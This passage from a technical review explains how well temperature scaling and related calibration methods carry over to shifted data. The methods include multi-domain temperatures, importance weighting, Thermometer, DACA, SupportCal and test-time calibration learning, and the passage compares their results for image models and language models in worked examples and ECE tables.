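The addition reduces overconfidence on shifted data but makes the model underconfident on source data. Roschewitz and colleagues found this trade-off on five of the eight tasks, including a chest X-ray task that used the same two datasets as the study above. The method needs no data from the target task, but it assumes that the shift will make the model overconfident. If the target data turn out to be like the source data, or easier, the ordinary temperature would work better.

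The texture photographs mattered more than the choice of correction. Energy-based scaling, which Kim and Kwon designed in 2024 for shifted data, computes a separate temperature for each input and normally uses texture photographs too. When other corrections used the same photographs, the methods did not differ significantly, and plain temperature scaling did at least as well. The 10% figure is less certain, because the researchers chose it after comparing results on the shifted test sets. The best share varied between datasets, and someone without target labels can't find it for a new task.

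For ensembles, the better order of scaling and averaging depends on whether the data has shifted. The earlier evidence, from data without shift, favoured averaging the networks' probabilities before applying a temperature. Roschewitz and colleagues also found that this order gave a lower ECE on source data for five of the eight tasks, but scaling each network before averaging was consistently better on shifted data. A likely reason is that an ensemble of calibrated networks is underconfident on source data, as shown earlier, which partly offsets the overconfidence caused by shift. Adding textures as well often made the ensembles worse on shifted data, perhaps because the two effects together lowered confidence too far.

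The same paper also found that models fine-tuned from foundation models were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, whichever correction was used. The fine-tuned models still benefited from temperature scaling with textures. Special training losses gave no consistent benefit once a post-hoc correction was applied.

For people who can't apply any correction, the best option was to train with both label smoothing, which moves a little of each label's probability to the other classes, and a penalty that directly rewards predictions with higher entropy. Under shift, models trained with both penalties on confidence had half the ECE of ordinary models on two of the tasks. Like the textures, these penalties often made calibration on source data worse.

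### Learning how the temperature varies

Someone with labels from several sources can do more than pool them. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, give the example of 20 hospitals that use the same model and a 21st that is about to start. A single temperature fitted on all 20 may suit none of them well. Their method instead learns how the best temperature depends on the input, in three steps:

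1. Fit an ordinary temperature on the labelled examples from each source.
2. Take the features that the network computes just before its logits, and fit a linear regression that predicts a source's temperature from the features of its examples.
3. For each new input, compute the features, predict a temperature and divide the logits by it.

Suppose the sources differ only in how blurred their images are, and the best temperature is 1.5 at a blur of 1 and 2.5 at a blur of 3. The regression predicts a temperature of 2.0 for a new hospital with a blur of 2. For a blur of 10 it predicts 6.0, but that is only a guess because no source had a blur close to 10.

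Yu and colleagues tested the method on sources they kept out of the fitting. The table gives the average ECE per new source, in percent.

| Data and network | Uncorrected | One temperature for all sources | Predicted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Corrupted ImageNet, BiT (a larger pretrained network) | 6.3 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Cell microscopy, ResNet-50 | 26.2 | 13.8 | 5.3 |
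| Landmark photographs, ResNet-50 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 9.8 |

The microscopy result is the most persuasive. The researchers fitted the method on four laboratory experiments and tested it on 14 others, where the predicted temperatures removed most of the calibration error that a single temperature left. Better calibration also made average confidence a better estimate of accuracy. On the new experiments, the estimate was off by an average of 13.7 points with a single temperature and 4.8 points with predicted temperatures.

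The ImageNet test was easier because the method had data from the weakest and strongest versions of each corruption and only had to interpolate to the three strengths between them. Part of the measured error on the landmark photographs is probably noise, because some sources had little more than 300 photographs. With 20 bins, even a perfectly calibrated model can show an ECE of about 8% on a sample that small.

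Predicted temperatures were slightly worse than a single temperature on some of the new sources. The large gains came on sources where the single temperature left an ECE above 8%. More flexible regression made little difference.

Yu and colleagues also prove a bound that shows when calibration on several sources should carry over to a new one. The error here is the average difference between the fitted confidence and the best confidence function for that source. Leaving out a term that shrinks with more data, the bound is

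$$\text{error on target} \;\le\; \text{average error on sources} \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,d \;+\; \lambda$$

The average gives more weight to the sources that most resemble the target. The distance $d$ measures how far the target inputs are from the closest mixture of source inputs. The last term, $\lambda$, is the error of the best single function for both the sources and the target. The method should therefore work if the new hospital's scans look like a mixture of scans from the other 20, and if similar scans warrant similar confidence at every hospital.

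Unlabelled scans are enough to check the first condition but not the second, as the earlier example of shadows on scans showed.

Roschewitz and colleagues call it highly impractical to assume access to several data sources that capture the coming shift. That is true for a team with one dataset, but less so for a company or hospital network that already runs the same model at many sites and labels some data at each.

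### Language models moved between tasks

Language models are often used on new tasks, so a temperature that carried over would be especially useful. The evidence so far suggests that whether a temperature carries over depends on how similar the tasks are. In the tests described earlier, Shen and colleagues kept most of the benefit when they reused a temperature across exam subjects, all with multiple-choice questions. When Jin and colleagues fitted a temperature on general instructions with free-text answers and applied it to multiple-choice questions, ECE rose for two of their four models.

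The change of format may explain much of the difference. In free text, a model predicts each token from its whole vocabulary, and many tokens are easy to predict from the ones before. For a multiple-choice question, only the logits of the answer letters count. A model can be underconfident at the first task and overconfident at the second, which would account for the low temperature Jin and colleagues fitted for Llama. They offer other explanations, including that a single temperature is too restrictive and that it overfits the calibration data. Llama's good result with matching questions is evidence against the first.

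Testing transfer between two sets of free-text questions would separate the effect of subject matter from the effect of format. Jin and colleagues ran such a test, training on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA, two collections of factual questions. They measured confidence by sampling several answers to each question and counting how many had the same meaning. They compared their method with other training methods and the unadjusted models, but not with temperature scaling.

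*Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a different correction, a learned function that turns a model's uncertainty scores into probabilities. When the labels came from a different set of questions, the correction still lowered ECE by an average of 13.9 points compared with the raw scores, though labels from the same set worked better. Transfer between TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions, was fairly stable. It was weaker whenever PopQA was involved, probably because that set asks about obscure people and things. A single temperature might carry over better or worse than this function, but as with images, the gains were smaller when the source and target were less alike.

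Some researchers avoid the problem by fitting a new temperature for every dataset. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) defends this practice as a very light form of fine-tuning, and cites Desai and Durrett's 2020 finding that pretrained language models needed recalibration for each new domain. In the test by Shen and colleagues, a temperature fitted on the target subject needed only about thirty labels to achieve a lower ECE than one fitted on all the other subjects.

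## Whether unlabelled data can replace the labels

People without target labels often have many inputs from the target task, such as unread scans or questions that users have asked. A network's outputs don't determine its best temperature, as shown earlier, so a method that uses only unlabelled inputs must assume something about how those inputs relate to the correct answers. Since 2019, researchers have tried methods based on several such assumptions, and each method can fail when its assumption is false.

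### The model's own predictions as labels

The easiest substitute for a correct label is the model's own prediction. But if every prediction counts as correct, the fitted temperature falls to zero. *Unsupervised Temperature Scaling* (Mozafari, Gomes and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by counting some inputs under more than one class. For each class, the method takes the inputs that the model assigns to other classes and computes the mean and standard deviation of their probabilities for this class. Any input whose probability for the class is at least the mean plus one standard deviation counts as an example of it. If the model labels an image "cat" but also gives "dog" an unusually high probability, the image enters the negative log-likelihood (NLL) once as a cat and once as a dog.

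Their justification is that either label is about equally likely near the boundary between two classes. But the method has to locate that boundary with the model's own probabilities. Suppose 16 of 100 two-class images pass the threshold for the class the model did not choose. The loss then has 100 terms that favour higher confidence and 16 that favour lower confidence, whether the model is right on 95 of the images or on 70.

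Mozafari and colleagues compared this label-free method with labelled temperature scaling on 11 combinations of network and dataset, using the same 20% of the test images for both fits. The label-free temperature gave a lower NLL in eight of them, which is suspicious because only the labelled fit minimises the real NLL. For one CIFAR-10 network, the label-free temperature of 2.67 gave an NLL of 0.268, against 0.301 for the labelled temperature of 3.23. Sampling error from fitting one number on 2,000 labelled images should raise the NLL by far less than 0.033, so the labelled fits probably missed the minimum, as in the group's earlier tests.

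The clearest failure of label-free fitting was for a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, where fitting with labels seems to have worked. The labelled fit gave a temperature of 1.80 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6%. The label-free fit gave a temperature of 2.49 and an ECE of 3.2%, higher than the uncorrected network's 2.6%.

### Source labels with new weights

Importance weighting assumes covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. Labelled source examples are then still good evidence about the target task, but in the wrong proportions.

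Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, derive the correction from the loss on the target task. Let $s$ be the source distribution, $t$ the target distribution and $\ell(x,y)$ the loss $-\log p_y(x;T)$ on input $x$ with label $y$. Multiplying and dividing by the source probabilities gives

$$\sum_{x,y} t(x)\,t(y \mid x)\,\ell(x,y) = \sum_{x,y} s(x)\,s(y \mid x)\,\frac{t(x)\,t(y \mid x)}{s(x)\,s(y \mid x)}\,\ell(x,y)$$

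The right-hand side is an average over source data, but its weights contain the unknown target labels. Under covariate shift $t(y \mid x)$ equals $s(y \mid x)$, so these two terms cancel and leave the weight $w(x) = t(x)/s(x)$, which depends only on the inputs. The temperature is then the one that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\bigl[-\log p_{y_i}(x_i;T)\bigr]$$

over the $n$ labelled source examples.

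In the earlier example of two hospitals, 60% of scans at the first hospital show a shadow, and the model is right on 75% of those and 87.5% of the other 40%. Its correct answers on scans with and without a shadow therefore make up 45% and 35% of all scans there. At the second hospital only 36% of scans show a shadow, so scans with a shadow get a weight of 0.36/0.60, or 0.6, and the others get 0.64/0.40, or 1.6. The weighted accuracy is 0.6 × 45% + 1.6 × 35%, or 83%, which gives a temperature of 1.89. Both results are exact if a shadow means the same thing at both hospitals.

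If the class frequencies have changed instead, the second hospital's best temperature is 3.18. The unlabelled scans are the same, so the weights are still 0.6 and 1.6 and the method still gives 1.89. That is worse than reusing the first hospital's unweighted temperature of 2.16.

Real inputs don't fall into two neat groups, so a model has to estimate the weights. A common approach is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input an 80% probability of coming from the target, that input's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

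Large weights make the fit unstable. Suppose 10 of 1,000 labelled examples have a weight of 50 and the rest about 0.5. The 1,000 labels are then equivalent to only about 40 equally weighted ones, by the standard formula that divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. If the target contains inputs unlike any in the source, $s(x)$ is zero and the weight is undefined. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) names both problems as limits of the approach.

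Pampari and Ermon keep the weights moderate by computing them from the features of a network trained to make source and target features look alike, instead of from raw pixels. They tested this on a digit classifier that was trained with labels only from the MNIST dataset and was right on 70% of the digits in another dataset, USPS. A temperature fitted on MNIST left the classifier poorly calibrated on USPS, but the weighted temperature calibrated it almost as well as one fitted with USPS labels.

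### Datasets matched by average confidence

Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, assume that a model's average confidence reveals how far the data have shifted. Their method has three steps:

1. Make five copies of the labelled source images, each more heavily pixelated than the last.
2. Fit a temperature to each copy and to the original set.
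3. Measure the model's average confidence on the unlabelled target images, and use the temperature from the set whose average is closest.

A hundred target images were enough for the last step. A simpler version, which needs no target images, fits one temperature to all six sets together. Like the texture photographs described earlier, it usually raises the temperature.

The table gives ECE in percent on three kinds of target data and includes two importance-weighting methods. CPCS minimises a weighted Brier score, and TransCal minimises a weighted ECE with corrections for bias and variance. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings of the ImageNet classes. For Office-Home, the table gives the average over 12 shifts between artworks, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. In VisDA, the shift is from computer-rendered objects to photographs.

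| Temperature | ImageNet-Sketch | Office-Home | VisDA (one of six networks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.29 | 13.95 | 18.44 |
| Source-fitted | 16.09 | 13.89 | 21.03 |
| Importance weighting (CPCS) | 38.79 | 13.89 | 21.89 |
| Importance weighting (TransCal) | 52.24 | 11.25 | 22.81 |
| Matched set | 10.71 | 14.32 | 18.68 |
| All six sets together | 15.86 | 12.47 | 9.04 |

Importance weighting made the ImageNet network's calibration far worse on drawings. Salvador and colleagues attribute similar failures on corrupted images to the large difference between source and target, which leads to bad weights when a network has been trained only on clean photographs. On Office-Home, where the networks had been trained to make the domains look alike, TransCal had the lowest average ECE.

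Matching by confidence worked well on drawings and on artificially corrupted photographs, but not on Office-Home. On four of the 12 Office-Home shifts, it gave the same ECE as the source-fitted temperature, presumably because the clean set was the closest match. From artworks to clip art, for example, both left an ECE of 28.1%, compared with 27.9% without correction. The method can't detect a shift that lowers a network's accuracy but not its confidence. Pixelation imitates other image damage well because both lower confidence and accuracy together, whereas a change of artistic style may lower only accuracy.

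### How a language model gets a confidence

The newer label-free methods are mostly for language models. Calibrating a language model with a temperature requires a fixed list of answers, which multiple-choice questions provide. The prompt contains the question and the options, and the model computes a logit for each possible next token. The logits of the letters A to D serve as class logits. If they are 12, 10, 9 and 9, softmax over the four letters gives A a probability of 81%, and a temperature of 2 lowers this to 55%.

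When the answer is free text, a second prompt can turn calibration into a two-class problem. After the model writes its answer, it is shown the question with that answer and asked whether the answer is correct. The probability of "Yes" is used as the confidence. Many papers call this P(True). To train or test the method, Shen and colleagues label an answer "Yes" if its wording is close enough to a reference answer.

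As shown earlier, no positive temperature can lower a two-class model's confidence in its answer below 50%, so temperature scaling can't calibrate a model that answers "Yes" with 90% confidence but is right only 30% of the time.

A model can also write its confidence as a number, but this worked worse in the tests by Shen and colleagues. For LLaMA-2-Chat 7B on the MMLU exam questions, stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.315, compared with 0.260 for the unscaled letter probabilities.

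### A temperature predicted from other tasks

Shen and colleagues' Thermometer assumes that the best temperature depends on the questions in the same way on a new task as on tasks that already have labels. A small neural network $\psi$ reads the features $\phi(x)$ that the language model computes just before its logits, and outputs a positive number for each question. The temperature for a new task is the average over its $N$ questions:

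$$T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\psi(\phi(x_i))$$

Training repeats the same calculation on labelled tasks. The program picks a task, averages the outputs of $\psi$ over a batch of its questions to get a temperature, and computes the NLL of the correct answers at that temperature. It then adjusts $\psi$ to lower the loss. A mild penalty keeps the temperature away from zero and from very high values. The language model stays fixed, and using Thermometer slows it by only about 0.5%.

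Unlike Yu and colleagues' two-step regression for images, Thermometer learns a nonlinear function in one step. Shen and colleagues found that one temperature per task gave slightly but consistently better calibration than a separate one for each question.

The next table compares Thermometer's average ECE on the 57 MMLU subjects with its ECE on MRQA, a collection of question-answering datasets with free-text answers. For MRQA, Thermometer was trained on six datasets and predicted temperatures for six others.

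| Temperature | MMLU | MRQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.260 | 0.127 |
| Source-fitted | 0.119 | 0.071 |
| Thermometer | 0.078 | 0.065 |
| Target-fitted | 0.062 | 0.029 |

On MMLU, Thermometer closed 72% of the gap between the source-fitted and target-fitted temperatures and reduced ECE on every subject. On MRQA, it closed only 14% of the gap. MMLU is the easier test because each subject had 56 others with the same format to learn from, while the MRQA datasets are fewer and differ more in style. With LLaMA on 23 varied tasks from the BIG-bench benchmark, Thermometer did not beat a source-fitted temperature by more than the margin of error. With FLAN-T5-XL, it had a lower ECE on 20 of the 23 tasks.

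The number of training tasks matters too. ECE on MMLU fell sharply when Shen and colleagues increased the training subjects from five to ten, and more slowly after that. They also prove that the average in the formula settles quickly as the number of unlabelled questions grows. The predicted temperature is therefore stable, but it can still be wrong if the new task relates to its questions in a way that no training task did.

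Thermometer therefore needs labelled data from other tasks instead of the target task. A company that already has dozens of labelled question sets can reuse them. It can also train Thermometer on a small model and apply it to larger ones in the same family. Temperatures predicted with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA also improved the calibration of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions.

### A better-calibrated model as the reference

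Luo and colleagues need no labelled tasks at all. Instruction tuning and similar training tend to make a language model overconfident, while the base model it started from is often well calibrated. Their method, DACA, runs both models on the unlabelled questions and chooses the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's. It minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence

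$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A}\sum_{k} b_{ik}\log\frac{b_{ik}}{p_{ik}(T)}$$

where $b_{ik}$ is the base model's probability for option $k$ of question $i$, $p_{ik}(T)$ is the tuned model's scaled probability, and $A$ is the set of questions on which the two models choose the same answer.

The part of this formula that depends on $T$ is the ordinary NLL with the base model's probabilities in place of the labels. Fitting $T$ normally requires labels only to compute the average logit of the correct class. DACA therefore replaces that number with the average of the tuned model's logits, weighted by the base model's probabilities.

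#### Why disagreements raise the temperature

Suppose the tuned model answers B, with a logit of 4 for B and 0 for the other three options. The base model prefers A and gives B only 20%. An infinite temperature would give every option 25%, which is still more than the base model gives B. Any finite temperature would give B even more, so fitting the temperature to this question would raise it without limit.

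Luo and colleagues state this as a rule for any question where the base model gives the tuned model's answer less than an equal share of the probability. *SupportCal* derives the exact condition, which also depends on the other logits. If the tuned model had given A a logit of 3.9, and the base model gave A 75% and B 20%, the best temperature would be finite.

The pull is harmful because the low probability the base model gives B partly reflects the base model's own weaknesses. In an invented set of 100 such questions, the tuned model always gives its answer a logit of 4 and the others 0, so its confidence is 95%. The models agree on 70 questions, where the base model's confidence is 85% and the shared answer is right 85% of the time. On the other 30, the base model gives the tuned model's answer an average probability of 20%, but that answer is right half the time.

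| Basis for the temperature | Confidence | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, all 100 questions | 65.5% | 2.30 |
| Base model, the 70 agreements | 85% | 1.41 |
| Correct labels, all 100 questions | 74.5% | 1.84 |

Using all the questions makes the tuned model underconfident. Dropping the questions on which the two models disagree removes this error but leaves the tuned model overconfident, because the remaining questions tend to be easier. Real logits vary between questions, and the overconfidence is smaller if the tuned model is less confident where the models disagree.

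#### How it compares with labels

Luo and colleagues tested DACA against temperature scaling with labels. The table gives ECE in percent for six of their comparisons.

| Dataset and model | Unadjusted | DACA | Labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Gemma-3-12B | 23.7 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| MMLU, Yi-1.5-34B | 16.2 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| MedMCQA, Qwen2.5-72B | 21.8 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| MedMCQA, Llama-3-70B | 19.8 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
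| MathQA, Qwen2.5-72B | 30.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| MathQA, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 15.2 | 7.5 | 3.0 |

Without labels, DACA removed at least half of the calibration error in five of the six cases and 41% in the other. It beat the labelled temperature on MMLU with Gemma, but this is weak evidence that labels are unnecessary, because the labelled sets had only about 27 questions per subject. For a model that is right 70% of the time, accuracy on 27 questions has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Even so, the labelled temperature had a lower ECE for most of the seven additional models tested on MMLU in the appendix.

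The larger calibration sets, which use 30% of each dataset, are a fairer test. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, DACA and labelled temperature scaling performed about equally, differing by less than the variation between random splits of the data. This is the best evidence in DACA's favour. On MathQA, neither method had consistently lower ECE, but labelled temperature scaling had the lower Brier score for four of the five models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DACA's ECE was more than twice that of the labelled method.

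The reference can be a base model other than the model's own. Developers rarely release the base versions of commercial models, so Luo and colleagues calibrated GPT-4o on MedMCQA using each of three small open base models as the reference. Its ECE fell from 21.2% to between 7.0% and 8.0%. Gemma-3-12B, the best-calibrated reference with an ECE of 4.4%, gave the best result, and Llama-3-8B, with an ECE of 9.5%, gave the worst.

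Results on free-text answers are much weaker than the ECE suggests. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Luo and colleagues used the probability of "Yes" as the confidence. DACA lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-32B from 31.0% to 5.2%, but left an NLL of 0.698 and a Brier score of 0.252. Giving "Yes" and "No" 50% each for every answer would score slightly better, at 0.693 and 0.250. This constant guess beats DACA on both measures for all six models in the test. For Qwen2.5-14B, the ECE was also still 25.4%. Because NLL is convex in the inverse temperature, the best temperature for every model must have been higher than the one DACA chose, which nobody could have detected without labels.

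#### Weighting the disagreements

DACA discards a large share of the questions. In the tests for *SupportCal* (September 2026), a tuned model and its base disagreed on a median of 29% of questions in MedMCQA and 47% in MathQA. As the researchers put more of these questions back at full weight, ECE fell until roughly 40% to 60% of them were included, then rose. Partial inclusion would also work in the invented example, where giving each of the 30 disagreements a weight of 0.45 would produce the correct confidence of 74.5%, but finding that weight requires knowing the accuracy.

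*SupportCal* estimates a weight for each question from how strongly the base model supports the tuned model's answer. It divides the base model's probability for that answer by its probability for the answer it ranks highest. If the base model gives A 40% and the tuned model's choice, B, 36%, the ratio is 0.9; if it gives them 70% and 7%, the ratio is 0.1. It then multiplies this ratio by the average of the same ratio in one to four other base models of similar size. Questions on which the tuned model and its base agree keep a weight of 1.

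The other base models are important. With the first ratio alone, Qwen2.5-14B had an ECE of 8.4% on MathQA, worse than DACA's 6.1%. Including one other base model lowered the ECE to 6.1%, the same as DACA's.

The earlier average improvements over DACA, from 6.65% to about 5.1% on MedMCQA and by a similar amount on MathQA, varied widely between models. All 12 models improved on MedMCQA, but about a third of the total gain came from Gemma-3-4B, which went from 9.2% to 2.9%. On MathQA, more than half of the gain came from Yi-1.5-9B, one of seven models. Most of the other improvements were small.

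Better weights can't correct a poor reference. On a three-class tweet sentiment task, the average ECE fell only from 16.6% to 15.1%. The base models may be miscalibrated on tweets, or one temperature may be too simple for the task.

#### The same idea for images

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Confidence Gap*, apply a similar method to CLIP, an image model that classifies a picture by comparing it with a short text for each class. CLIP is fairly well calibrated without further training. Test-time prompt tuning adjusts the text for each new picture to make CLIP's predictions on altered copies of the picture more certain. This raised average accuracy on 11 datasets from 64.0% to 65.2%, but also raised ECE from 4.3% to 11.3%.

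Liang and colleagues fit a temperature for each picture so that the tuned model's confidence on the altered copies matches the original model's. Average ECE returned to 4.3%. Unlike DACA, the method compares only the two models' highest probabilities, whichever classes they belong to, and keeps the pictures on which the models disagree.

A proof by Luo and colleagues helps explain why this works. If one model is given the confidence of a perfectly calibrated one, the remaining error comes from the difference in their accuracy. Prompt tuning changes accuracy by only about one point, so the original confidence still fits. If training raised accuracy by 20 points, the old confidence would be far too low.

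The method can still make calibration worse when the reference model is less well calibrated than the tuned one. On Caltech101, a set of object photographs, the original CLIP model had an ECE of 5.9% and the tuned model had 4.4%. Matching their confidence raised the tuned model's ECE to 6.1%.

### Agreement among repeated answers

A language model can also answer the same question many times, and Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, assume that the answers it gives more often are more likely to be right. Their method, test-time calibration learning, retrains the model, including the confidence it states in words, so unlike temperature scaling it can change the answers.

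For each unlabelled question, the model writes 32 answers, each with a stated confidence. If 24 of them are "17", the target confidence for "17" is 75%. Training rewards the model for stating a confidence close to this target, and separately for giving the most common answer. The confidence reward affects only the tokens that state the confidence, so a bad estimate doesn't penalise sound reasoning.

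Rewarding the most common answer makes it more common, which raises the target confidence. This feedback loop can continue until the model gives the same wrong answer every time with full confidence. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues take the targets from a stored average of past answers. Each round's answers make up only 1% of the updated average, so after ten rounds the original model's answers still have about 90% of the weight.

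They prove that training on these targets differs from training on the true chances of being right by at most $2\varepsilon$ in the squared loss, where $\varepsilon$ is the average difference between how often an answer comes up and how likely it is to be right. This guarantee is useful only when $\varepsilon$ is small, and measuring $\varepsilon$ requires labels. For example, if a model gives the same wrong answer 30 times out of 32, its target confidence is 94%.

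The table gives the average ECE on four sets of mathematics problems. The first column uses the probability of "Yes" without temperature scaling. The last column shows a method that uses the correct answers to train stated confidence.

| Model | Probability of "Yes" | Test-time calibration learning | Trained with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.248 | 0.112 | 0.028 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.376 | 0.141 | 0.067 |
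| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.219 | 0.140 | 0.065 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the last column as label leakage, because the model trained on the answers to the test problems. That column's results therefore make labels look more useful than they would be for new problems. Two of the four sets contain only 30 problems each, so their ECEs are noisy. The main comparison doesn't include a temperature fitted to labels, which would have shown how much of the improvement requires retraining.

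Training Qwen3-8B with the same labelled method on other mathematics problems gave an average ECE of 0.094 on the four sets, lower than test-time calibration learning achieved without labels. For Qwen3-4B, the average was 0.223, about twice the label-free result. Labels from mathematics helped much less on factual questions. Qwen3-8B still had an ECE of 0.730 on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. Label-free training on those questions then lowered it to 0.290, still a large gap between confidence and accuracy.
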